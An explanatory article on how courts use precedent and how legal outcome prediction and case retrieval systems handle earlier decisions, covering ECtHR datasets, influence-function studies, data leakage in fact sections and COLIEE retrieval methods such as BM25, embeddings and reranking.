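# Precedent retrieval in legal reasoning models that select the cases they rely on

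## How courts use earlier decisions and how prediction models work

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court uses as a reason for deciding its own case. In many countries, judges and lawyers argue largely from precedent. They look for past decisions that resemble the current dispute, then argue about whether the resemblance matters. Computer scientists have built outcome predictors, which are models that predict a court's decision from the facts of a case. Most of these models output a result without citing any earlier decision to support it. Some newer systems retrieve past cases and use them to make a prediction or write an argument. Judging these systems requires knowing how courts use precedents and how predictors process text.

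Suppose that Ana leaves her bicycle at a repair shop. The mechanic leaves it outside overnight without a lock, a thief takes it, and Ana sues for its value. Her lawyer finds a ten-year-old decision in which a tailor left a customer's coat in an unlocked shop, a thief took it, and the court ordered the tailor to pay. The judgment is thirty pages long, but Ana needs only its rule that a business that takes in a customer's property for repair and fails to secure it must pay if a thief takes it. This is the ratio decidendi, the rule or reasoning on which the outcome depended. The judge also remarked that a tailor would probably not have to pay for a coat lost in a flood. There had been no flood, so the remark did not affect the outcome. Lawyers call such remarks obiter dicta, "things said by the way", and later courts may consider them but need not follow them.

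Working out a ratio takes judgment. The coat case could be about coats, clothing, or anything a customer leaves for repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives a real example, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a beverage, but it was also a consumable and an article for human use, and the reach of the rule depends on which description one picks. Judges very rarely identify the ratio in their judgments, and even when they do, the exact wording does not bind later courts, which read the judgment as a whole.

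If the court in Ana's case reads the coat decision broadly, it can follow that decision and order the mechanic to pay. The result could be different if Ana had signed a note agreeing, in return for a lower price, that the bicycle could stand outside unlocked. Every condition in the old ratio would still hold, but the court could distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the present case differs in a legally relevant way. It would then rule that a business in the mechanic's position does not have to pay when the customer has accepted the risk.

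The court's freedom here has limits, which legal theorists have also expressed as formal models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new ruling must keep every condition of the old ratio and add to them, and it must still support the result in the earlier case. Ana's note meets these requirements because the owner of the coat had signed nothing. A court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it.

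### Which decisions bind

Whether the coat decision is binding depends mostly on which court made it. Courts form a hierarchy, and a lower court must follow or distinguish the decisions of the courts above it. In the United States, a federal trial judge cannot reject a ruling of the court of appeals for the judge's circuit. A decision from a lower court or a foreign court is at most persuasive, meaning the judge may adopt its reasoning but does not have to.

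Some courts can also overrule a precedent, declaring in a later decision that it no longer states the law. Appeal courts can generally overrule their own past decisions in certain circumstances, but they usually need more than a belief that the earlier court was wrong; the error may have to be plain. The coat case remains good law for customers who sign nothing if a later court has only distinguished it, but it loses its authority if a court overrules it, normally for past events as well as future ones.

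This describes common law systems, such as those of England, the United States and India, where court decisions form part of the law. In civil law systems, such as those of France and Germany, legislation is the official source of law, and a single judgment does not usually bind later courts. Earlier decisions still matter there, because under the doctrine of jurisprudence constante, a long series of decisions that apply a rule in the same way becomes highly persuasive.

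The contrast between English and continental courts is easily exaggerated. Luzius Wildhaber, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, wrote that continental courts "normally and regularly observe precedents" (quoted by Mowbray in *An Examination of the European Court of Human Rights’ Approach to Overruling*). In his view, English observers take the continental denials too literally, while continental observers think the English system is more rigid than it is.

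### The court in Strasbourg

Researchers who build outcome predictors often use cases from Wildhaber's own court, the European Court of Human Rights, partly because it publishes its judgments in a free database. The court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty whose numbered articles each protect a right. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. *The ECHR in 50 questions*, the court's guide for the public, explains that the court cannot take up a case by itself. Someone has to apply, nearly always an individual. The court rules on the merits of a complaint only if it finds the complaint admissible, which requires, among other things, that the applicant has first gone through the national courts.

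The court's attitude to precedent falls somewhere between the two traditions. In 2002 it described itself as "not formally bound to follow its previous judgments", but added that it should not depart from them without good reason. The legal scholar David Feldman, whom Mowbray cites, found that the court draws no real distinction between ratio and obiter dicta. Its procedures still give past decisions considerable weight. Three judges can dispose of a case when well-established case law already covers it, and a seven-judge chamber can pass a case to the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber when its ruling might conflict with an earlier judgment. The court also does something like distinguishing. The Council of Europe, its parent organisation, warns that a case that seems relevant can have features that make it inappropriate to follow.

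It can be hard to tell when the European Court of Human Rights has overruled an earlier decision. In 1979 the court found no violation where a Swiss district attorney had ordered a suspect's detention. In 1990, by twenty-one votes to one, it found a violation where another district attorney had ordered a woman's detention and then prosecuted her. The judges avoided the word "overruling", but Mowbray counts the 1990 decision as an overruling and Wildhaber called it an indirect one.

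A claim that the court rejects is different from a claim that nobody made. Suppose an applicant complains that police beat him (Article 3) and that his trial was unfair (Article 6), and the court finds a violation of Article 6 only. He lost on Article 3, whereas nobody raised Article 10.

### From facts to a predicted outcome

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for legal language models, includes two standard tasks based on the Strasbourg court's cases. Both give the model the facts of a case and cover ten articles. In Task A the model predicts which articles the court found violated, and in Task B it predicts which ones the applicant claimed. Task B is much like sorting texts by topic, because a story about government surveillance suggests the right to private life whoever wins. The data contain about 11,000 cases in order of date, with 9,000 for training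 and the most recent 1,000, from 2017 to 2019, for the final test. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) added a third version, in which the model receives the claimed articles along with the facts. This is closer to the judges' position, since they know the claims when they decide.

The basic predictor has an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns the facts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. A common encoder is BERT, a language model that can process at most 512 word pieces at once. Strasbourg fact sections often run to thousands of words, so for LexGLUE Chalkidis and colleagues had BERT encode each paragraph separately, giving 768 numbers per paragraph. A second, smaller network then adjusted each paragraph's numbers based on the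 other paragraphs. For each of the 768 positions, the program kept the largest value from any paragraph, which left one embedding for the whole case.

The classifier turns that embedding into a probability for each article. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, write the simplest version in essentially this form:

h = enc(f)

p(violation of article k, given f) = sigmoid(Wₖ · ReLU(V · h))

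Here f is the text of the facts and h its embedding. V and Wₖ are grids of adjustable numbers, called weights; all articles share V, while each article has its own Wₖ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the number for Article 6 passes a cut-off, usually one half, the model predicts a violation of that article. Training adjusts the weights, including those in the encoder, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the court reached in past cases. It does this by minimising the average of −log p over those cases, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

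Researchers usually score the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100). It combines precision (P), the share of predicted violations that are right, with recall (R), the share of real violations that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that predicts ten violations, gets eight of them right and misses eight others has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. In the LexGLUE tests, a version of BERT trained on legal texts scored 70.0 on Task A and 80.4 on Task B when all articles were counted together. The scores fall to 64.0 and 74.7 when averaged article by article, which gives rare articles the same weight as common ones.

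Those figures somewhat overstate how well the models perform. In Task A, a zero for an article can mean that the court rejected the claim or that nobody made it. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated these cases. Their standard model scored an F1 of 75.06 on violations found and 10.09 on claims rejected, slightly worse than the 11.12 from random guessing. A likely reason, which Santosh and colleagues point to, is that claims under some articles succeed so often that a model can do well by recognising the topic and predicting a violation.

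Valvoda and colleagues modelled the lawyer's step and the judge's step separately. One classifier estimates the probability that the applicant claims a violation of an article, and another estimates the probability that the court finds a violation if the applicant has claimed it. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the model assigns 0.72 to a violation, 0.08 to a rejected claim and 0.2 to no claim. Modelling the steps separately more than doubled the score on rejected claims, to 24.01, which is still poor.

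The data also have problems. Court staff draft the facts section during the proceedings but finalise it only after the judges have decided, so its wording may already favour the result. Many labels in one widely used dataset were also wrong. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced the dataset with the first tests of neural models on English-language cases, and its best model reached an F1 of 82.0 at predicting whether the court had found any violation. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found that only 652 of the dataset's 3,549 "non-violation" training cases were correctly labelled. Most of the rest were inadmissible, so the court had never ruled on their merits. As Santosh and colleagues had noticed, nearly all the inadmissible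 cases opened with the same stock sentence about the applicant and the applicant's lawyer, so a model could score well by detecting that sentence.

Large language models can write a legal assessment along with a prediction, but the outcome is still hard to predict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from 22 recent Article 10 cases. Its accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on the instructions. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 0.77, one case fewer than the model's best result. With so few cases, this is weak evidence about whether the model can predict better than the simple rule.

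### Absorbing past cases or looking them up

Past cases affect the basic predictor only through training. Each one shifts the weights a little, and afterwards the model has no access to the text of the decision. Valvoda and Cotterell observe that only the training cases could count as precedents for such a model. If a court overrules one of these cases, the case's effect on the weights remains until someone retrains the model. A lawyer who uses the model sees a probability for each article but no case names. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their models gave no justification for their predictions, and planned to include relevant case law.

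Alternatively, the system can keep the decisions in a case store, a searchable collection that it consults for each new case. A retriever ranks the stored decisions by their estimated relevance. One common kind computes an embedding for every stored decision in advance, then computes one for the new case and returns the decisions whose embeddings are closest to it. For Ana's case, a good retriever would rank the decision about the tailor's coat near the top, above decisions about bicycle accidents.

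A classifier can use retrieved cases as input. For example, *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) adds a retriever to a Strasbourg predictor of the kind described above. Language models usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program places the retrieved documents in the model's input alongside the question.

Raina and colleagues decided against retrieval because its mistakes could carry over into the legal assessment. They gave GPT-5.4 a list of the cases the court had cited, without their text, and asked it to cite them where they supported the model's own argument. Anything the model wrote about the content of those cases therefore had to come from its training or from the facts it was given.

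A system with a case store can add a new judgment without retraining, and a lawyer can read the cases it names. However, the names alone do not show whether those cases affected the answer. Valvoda and Cotterell wanted to connect the two by building retrieval into the predictor, so that it would select the precedents it bases its decision on, much as a judge does.

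## Why researchers proposed that models select their precedents

Valvoda and Cotterell based their proposal on a study of which training cases influence an outcome predictor's answers. They trained four predictors on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated how much each training case had affected each prediction. The estimates poorly matched the precedents cited in the court's judgments.

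Other researchers had tried to explain legal predictions by highlighting the words, sentences or paragraphs of the facts that most affected the result. Valvoda and Cotterell object that no accepted legal theory links single words to outcomes. Lawyers argue from whole cases and already know how to check them. They also have a reason to check, since clients can sue them for careless advice.

### Estimating the effect of one training case

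The direct way to measure a training case's effect is to delete it, train the model again and see how the prediction for a new case changes. Doing this for each of the more than 8,000 training cases would take as many training runs. Valvoda and Cotterell instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this technique from statistics to machine learning in 2017.

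Training minimises the average of −log p over the training cases. The value for a single case is its loss, written ℓ, and a confident and correct prediction has a low loss. Suppose that one training case, z, received a little extra emphasis, ε, because the program added ε·ℓ(z) to the quantity it minimises. The best weights would shift slightly, and so would the prediction for a new case, z′. The influence score is the rate at which the loss on z′ changes as ε increases from zero:

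ι(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how steeply the loss on z rises as that weight increases. Extra emphasis on z pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a movement of the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where a change would quickly worsen the predictions for other training cases. Finally, ∇ℓ(z′) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new case. The small T means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

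Suppose a model has a single weight, the slope of the loss is −0.5 for the training case and −0.4 for the new one, and the curvature is 2. The score is −(−0.4 × −0.5) / 2 = −0.1, so extra emphasis on the training case lowers the loss on the new case. Deleting the training case amounts to setting ε to −1/N, where N is the number of training cases, and would raise the loss on the new case by about 0.1/N.

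This formula therefore gives a helpful case a negative score, while measuring the effect of deleting the case gives a positive one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out this difference in sign. Valvoda and Cotterell treat a high score as indicating reliance, which makes sense only if the score measures the effect of deletion.

BERT's standard version has about 110 million weights, so its full Hessian, H, would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Programs approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without writing out H.

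### Sorting the precedents

The comparison also required a record of how judges had used past cases. Valvoda and Cotterell extracted the citations from the reasoning in each judgment, then dropped the training cases that nobody cited and the test cases that cited none. This left 8,344 training cases and 913 test cases, covering fourteen articles of the Convention and its protocols.

A citation alone does not reveal whether the court followed the earlier case or distinguished it, so they inferred this from the outcomes. They call a precedent "applied" if its outcome matches that of the new case and "distinguished" if its outcome is the opposite. It is also "positive" if the earlier court found a violation and "negative" if it rejected the claim. Take the applicant who complained of a police beating (Article 3) and an unfair trial (Article 6), and won only on Article 6. The scheme would sort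 earlier decisions as follows:

| Earlier decision | Category |
|---|---|
| Violation of Article 6 | Applied, positive |
| Article 3 claim rejected | Applied, negative |
| Violation of Article 3 | Distinguished, positive |
| Article 6 claim rejected | Distinguished, negative |
| Violation of Article 10 only | None |

This scheme only roughly approximates legal reasoning. A court might cite an earlier case that found a violation of Article 3 for the general test it set out, apply that test to milder treatment, and find no violation. The scheme would count the earlier case as distinguished, even though the court followed its rule. Many citations also fit none of the scheme's four categories. According to Valvoda and Cotterell, each training case is cited by at least one test judgment, which would make at least 8,344 citations, but at most 2,501 of them fall into a category. The scheme also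 leaves out overruling.

They applied the categories to two sets of cases. "Cited" precedents are those the judgment mentions. "Claimed" precedents are earlier cases in which applicants claimed a violation of the same articles, whether or not the judgment mentions them. Citations reflect one judgment's line of argument and can omit relevant cases, while shared claims bring in many cases that have little to do with the facts. Of the 7.6 million possible pairs of a training case and a test case, 2,012 are cited, applied and positive, and 643,377 are claimed, applied and positive. Distinguished precedents are much rarer, with 114 positive and 79 negative pairs among the citations.

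### How the models compared with the judges

Two of the four predictors, which Valvoda and Cotterell call Simple, follow the basic design and predict only whether the court found a violation. The two Joint predictors predict one of three results for each article: a violation, a rejected claim or no claim. In each pair, one predictor uses BERT as its encoder and the other uses LEGAL-BERT, a version trained on legal texts.

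To compare the models with the judges, the researchers labeled every pair of cases 1 if it belonged to a category of precedent and 0 if it did not. They calculated Spearman's ρ between these labels and the influence scores. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Model | F1 | Any precedent | Applied positive, claimed | Applied positive, cited | Distinguished positive, claimed |
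|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.013 | −0.026 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.008 | 0.020 |

The best correlation, 0.180, is weak. Correlations for applied negative precedents never exceeded 0.037, and those for distinguished precedents were all between −0.026 and 0.020. In a second check, a classifier that used only the influence scores to identify precedents reached an F1 of at most 0.27, compared with 0.18 for random guessing.

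Models that predicted better did not agree more closely with the judges. The model with the highest F1 had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest had 0.137. The comparison covers only four models with similar F1 scores, so it cannot establish that agreement falls as accuracy rises, but it does show that a model can have a good F1 without using precedent as judges do.

The correlation of 0.180 is for claimed precedents, most of which the judgments never mention. For the cases that judges did cite, the highest correlation is 0.013. These two values can't be compared directly, because ρ is bound to be small when one group is tiny. A model that ranked all 2,012 cited pairs at the top would still score only about 0.03, whereas the maximum for the claimed pairs is about 0.48. Assuming few tied scores, the published figures imply that a cited pair had a higher influence score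 than a randomly chosen other pair about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a claimed pair and 50% by chance. So the models agreed with the judges' actual citations at least as well as with the claimed precedents, but a citation seems to have added little to the effect of sharing an article and an outcome.

A training case gets a higher influence score almost automatically when it has the same outcome as the new case. Training on a case in which the court found a violation of Article 6 pushes the model towards predicting such violations, which lowers the loss on any new case where the court found one. A training case with the opposite outcome usually raises that loss. Distinguished precedents therefore tend to get low scores, even if the model has learned what separates them from the new case. Judges still use the cases they distinguish, so the sign of an influence score is a poor measure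 of that kind of use.

Valvoda and Cotterell also considered whether the models might rely on precedents that fit their own predictions, even wrong ones. When they sorted the precedents by predicted outcome instead of actual outcome, the overall correlation fell to between 0.007 and 0.032. They took this as further evidence that the models do not follow the doctrine of precedent. However, they define the influence score using the loss on the court's actual outcome. Unless they recalculated it for the predicted outcomes, the method itself caused some of the fall.

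### Facts written after the decision

Valvoda and Cotterell end by proposing two remedies. One is better data, because the facts in current datasets contain clues to the outcome. The other is to make retrieval part of a model's architecture, so that it can "explicitly select the precedent that its decision is based on", as a judge does.

The data are a problem because courts finalise the facts section only after deciding the case. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, argue that this makes the section part of the judge's argument. A judge who has decided for Ana will mention the missing lock, and may leave out that nobody had stolen anything on that street for years. A model that reads the judgment gets only the facts the judge selected, whereas the judge had all the evidence from both sides. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) adds that judges usually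 settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so the facts aren't available to anyone who wants a prediction beforehand. It proposes predicting from the evidence, which the parties normally collect before the case or early in it.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of case summaries reveals about the outcome. The study used 33,158 claims from judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Its models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written after being told to leave out the outcome. The best model used three-word phrases to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, with an F1 score of 62.27 out of 100. The researchers then used a language model to search the predictor's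 5,000 phrases for hints of the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and found 200. A model that received only those 200 phrases still scored 56.07, higher than employment-law specialists who read the same summaries and scored about 51.

Removing the 200 phrases before training lowered F1 by less than one point, to 61.62. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers audit them for such clues. That may be too optimistic, because the language model's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time in a sample of 30 phrases, so other clues probably survived. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that the judge left out. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models performed worse when they used Strasbourg documents from before the judgment, although those documents may also have lacked relevant information.

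Legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to the court, could help because they predate the decision. They set out each side's evidence and arguments, so a model could weigh competing accounts as a judge must. They also contain the precedents that the losing side relied on. As Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues observe, judges mostly cite cases that support their own conclusion. A model that gives weight to the loser's best precedent therefore looks wrong when researchers compare it with the judgment alone. But researchers can rarely obtain documents from before the decision in large numbers, and in the UK the tribunal's claim and response forms are still largely unavailable.

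### From diagnosis to remedy

The study's results support better data more directly than they support retrieval. The diagnosis depends on influence scores, whose reliability researchers dispute. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested these scores on image classifiers and found them fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found three main causes for the difference between the estimates and the results of deleting an example and retraining. First, the estimate starts from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Second, a term that keeps the calculation stable also holds the weights close to their trained values. Third, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after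 retraining comes from training for longer. Valvoda and Cotterell stopped training once the loss on a separate set of cases stopped improving, so the third cause probably affects their scores too.

Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near what they were. The estimates can still identify influential examples, but they do not measure the deletion effect that Valvoda and Cotterell set out to estimate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defends the deletion test as "not broken, just noisy". Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and this variation can hide the effect of one missing example. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on large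 language models in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models on a full collection of texts, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This let them identify what a model had learned from those sentences, and they checked whether influence scores could find the sentences. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one pattern ("there are few cars") were the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For another pattern ("the boy hurt himself"), it was at most 30%, although the scores worked better on models trained on less text.

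The errors were often partial matches. When a model trained on Wikipedia had learned a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Similarly, an influential Strasbourg case might share a country or a type of complaint with the new case but not the legal point. Valvoda and Cotterell do not report checking their scores against actual retraining, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

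Even perfect scores would provide little evidence about neural models in general. Valvoda and Cotterell attribute the weak correlations to a lack of sophisticated legal reasoning, but the evidence comes from two small encoders released in 2018 and 2020. These models learned from facts and outcomes, not from the judges' reasoning, and nothing in their training encouraged them to treat cited cases differently from uncited ones.

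Valvoda and Cotterell doubt that more data would help. In the Simple model, the correlation with distinguished negative precedents was weaker for the articles with the most training cases than for rarer articles. This suggests that more data might not help, but the articles also differ in many other ways, including the kinds of dispute they cover and how often claims succeed.

A weak correlation also doesn't show that retrieval would strengthen it. A retriever can return cases on the right topic but the wrong legal point, and a classifier can fail to use the relevant ones. Other remedies are also possible. Santosh and colleagues worked with legal experts to identify clues that predict Strasbourg outcomes but have no legal relevance. They then discouraged reliance on those clues through adversarial training, which penalises a model for using specified information. The passages that most influenced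 the resulting model's predictions matched the experts' choices better than those of ordinary predictors did, without a retriever.

The stronger argument for retrieval is that it makes reliance easier to test. Calculating an influence score requires the model's weights and training data and gives only an estimate. A retrieved case is part of the model's input, so a researcher can remove or replace it and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have since built predictors that take retrieved cases as input and language models that search for cases as they reason, and some have run such tests.

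### Deciding from examples

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) also gives a more general reason to base decisions on earlier ones. It compares judges with AI models, since the public has an interest in predicting and shaping the future decisions of both. Written rules are incomplete because no one can foresee every situation. Each decided case shows how a rule applies to particular facts, which clears up some of the rule's ambiguity and limits how far later decisions can depart from it. This makes later decisions more predictable, but past cases can still support more than one outcome, and Caputo accepts that a judge must then choose by considering values such as justice or good policy.

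Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past decisions with written rules as guides for judging online comments. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove a comment, and two groups of paid participants rated how toxic posts were. Some used written guidelines. Others saw the fifteen past cases whose text embeddings were closest to that of the new one and marked those that should count as precedents. The most common decision among the marked cases was the result. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks.

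Precedents did better in four of the five groups, raising accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo. In the fifth group, a Reddit community that judges personal conflicts, neither people nor the model improved significantly. Accuracy meant agreement with the moderators' actual decisions or the group's average rating, so these gains do not necessarily mean better decisions. The past decisions came from the same sources, so they carried information about local habits that the guidelines lacked. Counting decisions is also far simpler than working out a precedent's ratio and deciding whether it applies.

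Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to make their own decisions after marking the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. In the fifth group, where precedents had not helped, accuracy rose by 20 points when people decided freely. So in most groups, relevant cases improved accuracy only when the selected cases determined the result.

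## Finding the relevant earlier cases

A system that bases its decisions on precedents can use only the cases its retriever returns. The database may hold more than a million judgments, and the most accurate ways of comparing two cases are too slow to run on all of them. Retrievers therefore usually work in stages. Fast methods select perhaps 200 candidates, slower ones rank them, and the system keeps the top few.

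The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) tests such systems every year on judgments from the Federal Court of Canada. The organisers remove the names of the cited cases from each test judgment, and the teams' programs must find those cases in a collection of decisions. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 winner, which follows most of the usual steps.

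### From a long judgment to a short list

The program first discards material that is unlikely to help. It removes French text and any case decided after the test judgment, because a court cannot cite a future decision. It also removes any case that is itself a test judgment, because other judgments in the data rarely cite these. This last rule relies on how the organisers built the competition and would not apply to a lawyer's database.

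The date rule depends on accurate dates. In *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed why their system finished fifteenth of 22 teams. They had extracted years from the text automatically, and 12.7% of the cited cases among their candidates appeared to be more recent than the judgments citing them. A strict date filter made their results worse.

The next problem is that COLIEE judgments can run to 60,000 words, more than many embedding models can process at once. Keeping only the beginning works badly, because the first few hundred words are mostly formalities. When Cho and colleagues embedded the first 512 word pieces of each judgment, the top 200 results contained 43.5% of the cited cases, compared with 61.1% when they used 4,096 word pieces. Ngo and colleagues split each judgment into chunks and embedded each one separately.

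A retriever can compare texts by their words or by their embeddings. The standard formula for matching words is BM25, which gives a stored case d a score for a query q:

BM25(q, d) = sum over the words t in q of IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L))

Here f is the number of times the word t occurs in d, and L is the length of d divided by the average length of a stored case. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. A simple version is ln(N/n), where N is the number of cases in the store and n is the number that contain the word. If 100 of 10,000 cases contain "unlocked", its IDF is about 4.6. If 9,900 contain "court", its IDF is about 0.01, so sharing that word with Ana's file adds almost nothing to a case's score.

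The number k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score. With k₁ at 1.2 and a case of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, three multiply it by 1.57 and ten by only 1.96. The number b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the score is corrected for length, since a long judgment contains more words of every kind. Cho and colleagues found that changing these two settings raised the share of cited cases in the top 200 from 57.0% to 63.0%, without any training. They attribute the gain to a lighter penalty on length, but their best setting for b was 1, the heaviest penalty, so the explanation cannot be right as it stands.

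BM25 has an obvious weakness in Ana's case. Her file mentions a bicycle and a mechanic, while the decision she needs mentions a coat and a tailor. Embeddings can bridge that gap, because they can be similar even when the words differ. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (|q| · |d|)

The bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

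Ngo and colleagues had several embeddings per judgment, so they found each query chunk's highest similarity to any chunk of the stored case and added up the results. Suppose Ana's file has one chunk about the missing lock and one about the bicycle's value. If their best matches in the coat decision have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the decision scores 1.5, even if the rest of it is about something else.

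Many systems combine word-based and embedding-based search. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the original search scores and adds up 1/(60 + r) for a case's rank r in each list. A case that both lists rank tenth gets 0.0286, slightly more than the 0.0264 for a case ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other. When Cho and colleagues used this method to add embeddings of the longer texts to their word-based search, the share of cited cases in the top 200 rose from 57.8% to 64.9%, which suggests that the two kinds of search find partly different cases.

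The candidates then go to a reranker. Unlike an embedding model, which processes the current case and a candidate separately, a typical reranker processes them together, so it can relate a detail in one to a detail in the other. In one version of their system, Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate was relevant, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Another version used a small neural network that received BM25 scores, embedding similarities, ranks and facts such as the area of law. The version with the small network had a final F1 of 0.422, compared with 0.388 for the one with fine-tuned language models.

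Rerankers can also make a list worse. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) tested three of them, without further training, on judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The task was to find the paragraph that a given paragraph cites. Simple word matching scored 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right paragraphs near the top, and the rerankers lowered this to between 0.430 and 0.583.

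Finally, the program must determine how many cases to return. Judgments in the Canadian data cite about four on average, but the number varies widely. Ngo and colleagues trained a model to predict the number for each judgment. Cho and colleagues tried six rules that adapt the cutoff to each judgment, and all six did worse than a single fixed cutoff.

### Similar stories and different legal issues

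These methods look for similar texts, but two cases can have nearly the same story and raise different legal questions. Feng, Li and Ng (2024), in *Legal Case Retrieval*, give the example of two people who each break into a pharmacy and steal antibiotics, one taking $908 worth and the other $998 worth. California's threshold for grand theft lies between these amounts, so the first has committed petty theft and the second grand theft. The two stories match almost word for word, and neither shows that the $90 difference matters, so a retriever would need to take the statute into account.

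In practice, similar wording also leads searches to the wrong passages. Rampisela and colleagues compared 69 paragraphs with each of about 470,000 others. For roughly two thirds of the 69, the paragraph with the closest wording was not among those known to be relevant, although some of these matches may have been relevant. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) describes a search about the disclosure of electronic data that returned passages from the wrong legal doctrine because they shared keywords with the query.

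A single judgment can also settle several issues. The 1995 Bosman ruling, which freed footballers to change clubs when their contracts end, dealt with the free movement of workers. Rampisela and colleagues explain that it also dealt with the court's jurisdiction, the application of treaty rights against private bodies, and whether the ruling applied to earlier transfers. A later case about jurisdiction might cite Bosman without involving sport or employment. An embedding of the whole judgment mixes these issues together, which is one reason to search by paragraph.

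*ECtHR-PCR* (T.Y.S.S, Haddad and Grabmair, 2024) used the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases as queries and searched either the facts or the legal reasoning of earlier judgments, to test which matters more. The results favoured the view that a case becomes a precedent in that court more because of its reasoning than because its facts are similar.

Some systems therefore identify the legal elements of a case, the conditions that the law requires for an offence or claim, before they search. *LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) discusses a Korean offence with three elements: fabricating sexual images, distributing them and seeking profit. Someone who posts such images without selling them has committed a different offence, as has someone who sells real footage from a hidden camera.

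Kim and colleagues trained a language model to write out the elements of a case from its text. As the model writes, a program restricts it to word sequences that occur in the store, so every phrase can be traced to at least one case. If the model begins with a date or a place, it can continue only with text from cases that share that detail, so the training examples start with legally informative words.

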